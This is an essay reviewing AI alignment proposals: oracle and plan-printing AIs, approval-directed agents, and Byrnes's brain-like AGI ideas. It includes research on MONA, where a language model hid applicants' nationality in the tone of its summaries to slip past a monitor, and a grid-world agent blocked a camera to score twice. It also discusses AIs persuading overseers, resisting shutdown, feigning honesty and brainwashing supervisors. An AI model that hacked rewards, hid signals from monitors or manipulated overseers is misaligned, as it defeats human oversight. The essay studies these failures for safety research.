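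The same reader argued that finding a cure takes a long search through possibilities, which can turn up surprising and dangerous solutions. Byrnes didn't think search was dangerous in itself, since ordinary programs search through text. He would ask follow-up questions about how a proposed drug works and how it might affect a typical person's life in 20 years. These questions help only if the system answers them honestly, and its honesty was in doubt.

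Another reader feared that training might create a component with aims of its own (the inner alignment problem), because predicting people who pursue goals could require something that pursues goals. Byrnes answered that he was assuming a known, fixed learning algorithm that would produce a passive store of concepts and the connections between them. But a trained network can contain procedures as well as facts, so knowing how the training works doesn't rule out a learned planner.

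### The Earth without AGI

Byrnes also added a design to the thread's list that combines the plan-printing AI with the counterfactual oracle. The AI considers an Earth with no AGI, works out the most probable scenario in which a small group achieves the goal, and describes it. For Alzheimer's, it would describe the most probable way a small team of researchers could find a cure.

In the self-supervised learning post, Byrnes gave his reasons for liking such questions. The answer has to work in the real world and be something people would plausibly try. A superintelligent biologist with alien motives might exploit a loophole in the definition of "cure", whereas human researchers mostly look for the sort of cure patients want. The imagined world also contains no AGI that could make its own prediction come true. Byrnes thought this design was more likely than the others to give a reasonable plan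 on the first try, though he still wanted people to ask follow-up questions before using it.

The question rules out many strange plans, but the most probable route to a goal isn't always acceptable. World peace was another of Byrnes's examples, and a small group's most likely way to achieve it might be conquest.

### Can a printed plan do harm?

One commenter argued that reading the plan could be enough to carry out its first step. Suppose the fastest way to cure Alzheimer's is to let the AI run the laboratories. The plan-printing AI might then print a plan to persuade the director to give it control, including the most convincing argument for doing so. Just reading the plan would expose the director to that argument. The AI doesn't need to intend any deception, because the plan is the best one by its standard.

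The same commenter imagined a distant superintelligence that would help with the goal only if people drew a certain magic circle. If the AI took this possibility seriously, it might print the circle as part of its best plan, and the pattern could persuade the reader or hack the computer. This scenario is much more speculative than the argument addressed to the director.

The commenter had first raised both objections against the approval-directed agent. When someone asked why a plan with a hidden second purpose would win more approval than one designed purely for approval, the commenter admitted to mixing up the designs and said the objections applied to the plan-printing AI instead. The questioner then agreed with both points. So printing a plan lets people refuse an action they object to, but it doesn't protect them from being persuaded by an argument.

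A broader objection was that any decoupled AI "wants" to be coupled, since solutions that affect the world give it the highest expected utility. A commenter replied that this is true of the counterfactual oracle but not of the approval-directed agent. The objection seems too general to me. The plan-printing AI picks the plan that would have the best results *if carried out*, and that rule doesn't reward it for getting people to carry the plan out. The danger comes from plans whose text has effects of its own, or from training that produced a different rule.

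Another commenter proposed an AI that reaches its goal with little effect on the outside world. Someone warned in reply that the goal would still shape the AI's behavior, so calling it decoupled might give a false sense of security. Yet another commenter thought decoupling would help with a broad class of incentive problems, including resistance to shutdown and reward tampering, and suggested imitation learning as another example of a decoupled design.

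Another commenter noted that it is easy to build an AI that isn't a consequentialist agent, such as one that chooses actions in alphabetical order. But that AI would be useless, so people would choose one that optimizes well. It might optimize well enough to take a drastic step such as rewriting itself as an agent.

### The case for oracle AI

The worry about what people would choose also has an economic version, which Byrnes had tried to answer two months earlier. An oracle AI only answers questions and takes no other action. By Byrnes's definition, a phone assistant that can call a hospital is already an agent. Gwern had argued in 2016 that even a safe oracle would lose out commercially, because an AI that can act does more and does it faster. In his defense of oracle AI, Byrnes took for granted that somebody could build a safe and capable oracle, which he didn't think would be easy, and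 gave five reasons why competition need not doom it:

1. People could ask a weak oracle how to build a stronger one, or how to design a safe agent.
2. However capable a safe AGI becomes, somebody will be tempted to build a more powerful and less safe one. Society will have to agree to stop somewhere, and it could stop at oracles.
3. A rogue employee could probably turn a safe agent into a dangerous one by deleting the code that makes it ask permission. Converting an oracle should take more work.
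4. Outside auditors have at least a chance of checking a rule that an AGI may only put pixels on a screen. A rule about how much impact an agent may have would be much vaguer.
5. Oracles may need to last only until better ideas replace current thinking about AI. Byrnes took this argument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and said he hated it, but he saw some truth in it.

The fourth reason is the strongest, but a commenter pointed out that people could remain technically in the loop without making much difference. If a hospital follows every recommendation the oracle makes, the oracle is in effect running the hospital. Companies also have reasons to remove the person altogether, as in high-frequency trading, where waiting for a human costs money. A company that had steadily upgraded its automated systems would insist that its next upgrade was still narrow AI, exempt from any rule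 about AGI. Byrnes replied that he was comparing the difficulty of two coordination problems, and conceded that the comparison wouldn't matter if society couldn't solve either one.

### What Byrnes thinks now

In 2022 Byrnes added a note to the oracle post saying that it had some errors and was "certainly not reflective of my current thinking". He also noted on the self-supervised learning post that the direction no longer excited him. He later wrote that non-agentic AI would probably help with safety but would be too weak to solve the larger problem that somebody else will eventually build an agentic AGI.

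*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a more technical reason to expect limits in systems trained by imitation, which for Byrnes includes self-supervised training on text. He uses "continual learning" to mean learning that permanently changes a system's weights (the numbers set by training) and lets it keep building new knowledge on old. His example is a program that learns an Atari game by trial and error. Suppose a second system learns to imitate this program by watching it improve over a million steps, and developers then freeze the imitator's weights. To keep improving as the original would, the imitator would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes without changing its own weights. Byrnes thinks no practical system can do this.

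He predicts the same for people. A language model can imitate somebody as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying an existing branch of mathematics. But Byrnes doesn't think it can imitate years of work that create a new field. In the comments he proposed a test: train a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then give it linear algebra textbooks to read without changing its weights. He predicted the model couldn't build on what it read, and noted that nobody had run the experiment.

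One commenter answered that the model could write explanations for itself, read them back, and learn through reinforcement which kinds help. Byrnes replied that the notes are just more textbook. Each time the model produces more text, it has to make sense of everything again with the same weights and a limited number of sequential steps. The commenter thought well-chosen notes could reduce how many steps it needs, and the two didn't resolve the disagreement.

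Some AI developers are more optimistic about continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees some evidence that it is "not as difficult as it seems", and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. They and Byrnes could all be right, because Byrnes's claim doesn't cover systems whose developers keep updating the weights. He also warns readers not to conclude that language models are dumb or can't scale to superintelligence.

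The argument counts against Byrnes's 2019 proposals, though he doesn't apply it to them. He had wanted developers to freeze the oracle's world model for safety, but he now expects that a frozen model couldn't develop a new field. If curing Alzheimer's takes decades of new biology, an oracle asked about the Earth without AGI would have to predict what the researchers there would learn along the way.

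## Approval-directed agents, from Turner's alternative to Byrnes's brain-like AGI

Turner offered the approval-directed agent, an idea from Paul Christiano, as a more robust design. *Approval directed agents* (Christiano, 2014) describes an agent called Arthur with a human overseer called Hugh. For each decision, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

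Arthur usually predicts Hugh's ratings instead of asking for them, so Hugh can oversee many agents at once, and the imagined Hugh can spend hours on a choice that the real one would never have time for. The drawback is that an action must look good to both of them. If Arthur plays chess this way, he makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano hoped to lessen this drawback by having Hugh judge smaller steps, such as which lines of play to explore, and by letting each agent help Hugh oversee a more capable successor.

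Arthur's choices depend a lot on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano's remedy is for Hugh to rate actions by how much is at stake. Suppose Hugh still gives the right choice 1, but gives −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and 0.9 for stopping when the bridge was safe. Driving then has an expected rating of 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 and stopping has about 0.9, so Arthur stops.

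### Why Turner expected milder failures

If a robot in an assistance game becomes confident in a wrong belief about what people want, it uses all its ability to pursue the wrong goal. Arthur, by contrast, takes a bad action when he overestimates how Hugh would rate it, but that error gives him no reason to disable his off switch. He would do that only if he also predicted a high rating for disabling it.

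Turner therefore thought that errors in prediction "almost certainly don't produce a policy adversarial to human interests." He added in the comments on *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* that only a very specific kind of policy pursues instrumental subgoals, and that maximizing a signal reliably produces that kind of policy but hardly anything else does. Christiano had similarly argued that if Hugh were apathetic and judged actions only superficially, Arthur would do careless work, which people would soon notice, whereas a machine with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the problem.

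I find this persuasive for errors scattered at random among a few actions, but less so for a capable agent with a huge number of actions to choose from. Taking the highest-rated action is also a kind of maximization, so if one harmful action in a million has a mistakenly high rating, an agent that checks all million will take it. Christiano saw that Hugh might overrate actions he didn't understand, and that an agent maximizing his approval might seek these out. Christiano proposed making Arthur's internal steps approval-directed as well, since Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for his own mistakes. But he wasn't sure that anyone could build an intelligent agent without goal-directed behavior inside it, and he called this probably the most important question to follow up.

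### Objections in the thread

One commenter didn't see why Christiano's design should be more robust than Russell's. Like Russell's, it needs an accurate model of the person as a starting point. It also needs a definition of "considered it at length", and different definitions can give different answers. Christiano worried that someone who thought for a very long time might stop caring about the real world or decide they were living in a simulation. He preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk, which is easier to predict.

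Turner replied that he was comparing how badly the designs fail, and that both could have the same problems. He thought a poor model of Hugh's reflection would make an approval-directed agent less useful but not disastrous. He also thought the agent could avoid the problem of locating a human in its world model, because developers could train a predictor on examples of Hugh's considered ratings and have the agent follow it. He said he held these opinions lightly. The commenter leaned toward Christiano's approach anyway, mainly because they understood it better than Russell's.

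Training on examples means designers don't have to write down a definition of the person. But somebody must still supply the ratings, and if Hugh spent thirty seconds on each, the predictor would learn his thirty-second judgments. Christiano was less comfortable with this version than with asking a question in plain language, and said he wouldn't use it where the stakes were high.

Another commenter argued that an approval-directed agent has a reason to be accurate only when accuracy brings approval. If it discovered that God isn't real, and its overseer would disapprove of it learning that, it would do better to hide the discovery or act as if it had never made it. Turner answered that its internal model would still be accurate. The commenter replied that this depends on whether the overseer would approve more of an agent that knows the truth and conceals it or one that never learns it.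 Some work on algorithmic bias, for instance, is meant to keep systems from drawing certain conclusions even when those conclusions would improve accuracy.

Turner explained that the passage was about ordinary maximizers, and the commenter apologized for missing that. Nobody returned to the objection as it applies to approval-directed agents, though it still seems right to me in that case. If Hugh thinks carefully, he may well prefer an agent that tells him unwelcome truths, but then the agent is honest only because Hugh values honesty.

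### Training on approval

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a training method whose target they describe as similar to Christiano's. The senior author, Rohin Shah, had defended Russell's approach on fully updated deference. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers wouldn't want.

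Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action for the reward it brings now plus all the reward that follows:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

MONA drops the later rewards and adds an overseer's approval, which is a judgment, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the action will be later:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

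In one experiment, a language model summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected the application based only on the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow gave the correct decision 70 percent of the time and nationality gave it every time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

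The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded 0.4 without alerting the monitor. It had learned to write gloomier summaries for English applicants than for otherwise identical Welsh ones, and then to base its decisions on their tone. The MONA model stayed at about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions. Its training gave the summary no credit for the later decision, so hiding a signal in the summary earned no extra reward.

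The same team also used a small grid world in which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want it to push in one box. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), Nathan Heath took the success rates from the team's released results and then tried replacing the perfect approval signal with a learned one:

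| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The perfect approval came from a policy that already did the task as intended, so the original comparison couldn't show what happens when the overseer is wrong. Heath's learned version predicts the chance that an action belongs to intended behavior and the chance that it belongs to hacking, and uses the difference as approval. With it, the agent mostly failed at the task without cheating, which is roughly what Turner predicted for a poor approval model. But as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. He trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most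 configurations once.

A result from the original team counts slightly against Turner. When they added a lot of random noise to the approval signal, the agent hacked more than it did with no approval signal. Moderate noise did less damage, and even with a lot of noise they could find a planning horizon at which the agent did well without hacking.

Farquhar and colleagues give their clearest warning about the source of approval in a variant of the loan task, where they let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent soon went back to conveying nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to the tone. The team concludes that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out.

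This limits what the agent can learn, as Christiano expected. It would probably never find something like AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled expert Go players until they saw how the game went. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering a user or making one bad action look good to gain approval.

### Byrnes's return to the idea

Byrnes wrote about approval-directed agents in March 2026, in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's later program for building such agents. Byrnes has never believed that its algorithms would work very well, partly because he sees limits in learning by imitation, but he thought the underlying idea might still be viable without them.

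He starts from a comparison that the alignment researcher Abram Demski made in 2018. An agent that wants its utility function to return a high number can edit the function. It won't do so if it judges the plan to edit by the function it has now. Demski suggested that approval-directed agents apply the same trick to a human judge:

| How the agent judges a plan | What it makes of tampering |
|---|---|
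| By the score its utility function will give later | Good, since an edited function can give any score |
| By its present utility function | Bad, since the edit achieves nothing it now values |
| By what the person will say later | Good, since a deceived or brainwashed person may say anything |
| By its present model of the person | Bad, since the person as they are now would object |

Suppose Hugh would rate an honest report 6 and a false one 9, because he would believe it. An agent that seeks his future rating writes the false report. An agent that uses its present model of Hugh to predict how he would rate the whole plan, including the lie, might predict a −10 and reject the plan. Being certain that Hugh would never find out doesn't raise the predicted rating, because the agent is predicting how he would rate the plan if he knew about the lie.

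Byrnes thinks that people sometimes work this way. He imagines someone named Alex, who greatly admires a man named Hugh and believes that Hugh prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval and might be able to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. But as soon as Alex considers the trick, he imagines how appalled Hugh would be, and the plan becomes unattractive. Alex may still go ahead if other motives are stronger. Hugh doesn't have to be honest himself, or even alive, since Alex responds only to the Hugh he imagines.

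To explain this, Byrnes proposes an innate drive called Approval Reward. When Alex thinks that someone he admires feels good about him, his brain produces a reward. Over time, he learns to feel good when he just imagines that person's approval, and eventually when he thinks of himself as honest. On this account, ordinary pride is a reward that Alex gets while he is still deciding what to do. Byrnes presents this as a hypothesis about the brain and supports it in the post with everyday experience.

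The example matters to him because he expects brain-like AGI to choose plans much as people do. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) describes it as a form of model-based reinforcement learning. The system learns a model of the world, uses it to think of possible plans, and assigns each thought a positive or negative value. He writes that someone who loved the moon wouldn't alter their own mind to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling was the moon, because the plan would look bad by their present values. If pride can lead a person to consider an imagined Hugh when judging plans, something similar might lead an AGI to consider a human supervisor.

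### Two unsolved problems

A real supervisor can't judge every plan the AGI considers. Byrnes estimates that a person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and a useful AGI would need billions or trillions of judgments on plans written in terms that people can't read. The AGI therefore needs a learned stand-in for the supervisor, which may judge differently from the real person. If the imagined Hugh is a little more forgiving of lies than the real one, he would approve some lies, and a capable planner might find them.

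The other problem is that the stand-in knows only what the person knows. Byrnes imagines an AGI working on nanotechnology that considers trying "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. The current supervisor doesn't know what this means, so a faithful model of the supervisor can't judge it either. A commenter suggested rewarding the AGI for explanations that the simulated supervisor can follow, since even a strange new concept must come from simpler ones. This would help with ideas that people can learn in a reasonable time. The AGI would have to give up any other ideas or act on them without a real judgment.

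Byrnes noted in the comments that a role model can guide a person's conduct without being able to assess that person's work. A physicist might take pride in behaving in ways that Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, though neither could evaluate string theory. But an AGI would sometimes need to understand a technology to know whether using it was honest or safe.

A commenter in the same discussion made the most direct challenge to the learned stand-in, asking what would ground imagined approval, since no feedback would correct it if it drifted away from what is actually good. Byrnes replied that the post contained no plan for alignment and that he had none. He studies people as the Wright brothers studied soaring birds, to learn principles that an engineer might use differently. Some people act on pride in a virtue even when they are sure that nobody will find out, or that those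 they care about most will despise them for it. Byrnes argued that if a few people sometimes do this, a brain can do it, and he can try to work out how.

That answers the objection that such motives are impossible, but not the question about feedback, which Byrnes comes closer to addressing in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026). If developers keep correcting the AGI's sense of right and wrong with new examples, new technology will eventually create cases where the examples no longer reflect what the developers meant. If they stop, the AGI will keep learning about the world until its old lessons no longer mean what they did. He finds both options intuitively unacceptable but leans toward continuing the corrections, because human societies already work that way.

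### Honesty or the appearance of it

The *Notes* also cast doubt on using the story of Alex and Hugh as a design. Suppose developers arrange for an AGI to admire Hugh and reward it when he approves. Whenever it earns the reward, it has come across well to Hugh, but it may not always have been honest, so Byrnes expects it to learn to *seem* honest first. He thinks an AGI that seeks immediate approval will be sycophantic, and one that seeks eventual approval will try to brainwash people.

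He also worries that power could undermine honesty. Part of him suspects that people stay honest because they can picture being caught, and a superintelligence could make plans with no real chance of that. But he dreads being caught even in lies the other person wouldn't mind, and he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing when he is sure he is right, so his own honesty seems to depend more on pride than on fear. He concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

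Byrnes would rather start from an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. He thinks that in people like him these grow into pride in finding out what is true and telling others. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" and would have it study the dangers of superintelligence and discuss the options with people. The plan would partly answer the 2019 objection about approved falsehoods, because the AGI would take pride in telling people unwelcome truths. Byrnes calls this his favorite plan, but he also says that he hates it and expects it to fail.

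### Goals defined by what people would want

Under Russell's first principle, a machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, which he defines by how people would rank whole future lives. Byrnes discusses goals of this general kind in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, without mentioning Russell or assistance games. He writes that he doesn't know how to make a brain-like AGI single-mindedly pursue a goal as complicated as "what an idealized version of us would want".

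The difficulty is that programmers write a brain-like AGI's reward function, but its goals form through learning. Byrnes has ideas for installing goals that are simple or concrete, that developers can check immediately, or that concern people's feelings. For example, in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, he described how developers could look for the activity inside the AGI that corresponds to "human flourishing", perhaps by having it watch videos in which people use the phrase, and then assign that concept a very high value. He had no idea where this would lead, but thought it might turn out well.

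He didn't think the same method would work for "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer. People can recognize many examples of flourishing, but Byrnes couldn't say whether any given future matched humanity's extrapolated wishes. The closest things to the concept in his mind were philosophical blog posts. Installing "I am being helpful and open to correction" seemed hard to him for a different reason, because developers would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful, and its actions would look the same if it were only pretending.

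In a CIRL game, by contrast, the designers write down the objective, so nobody has to find a concept inside a trained system. The difficulty Byrnes describes would apply to Russell's principle if developers tried to make it the goal of an AGI that learns its goals.
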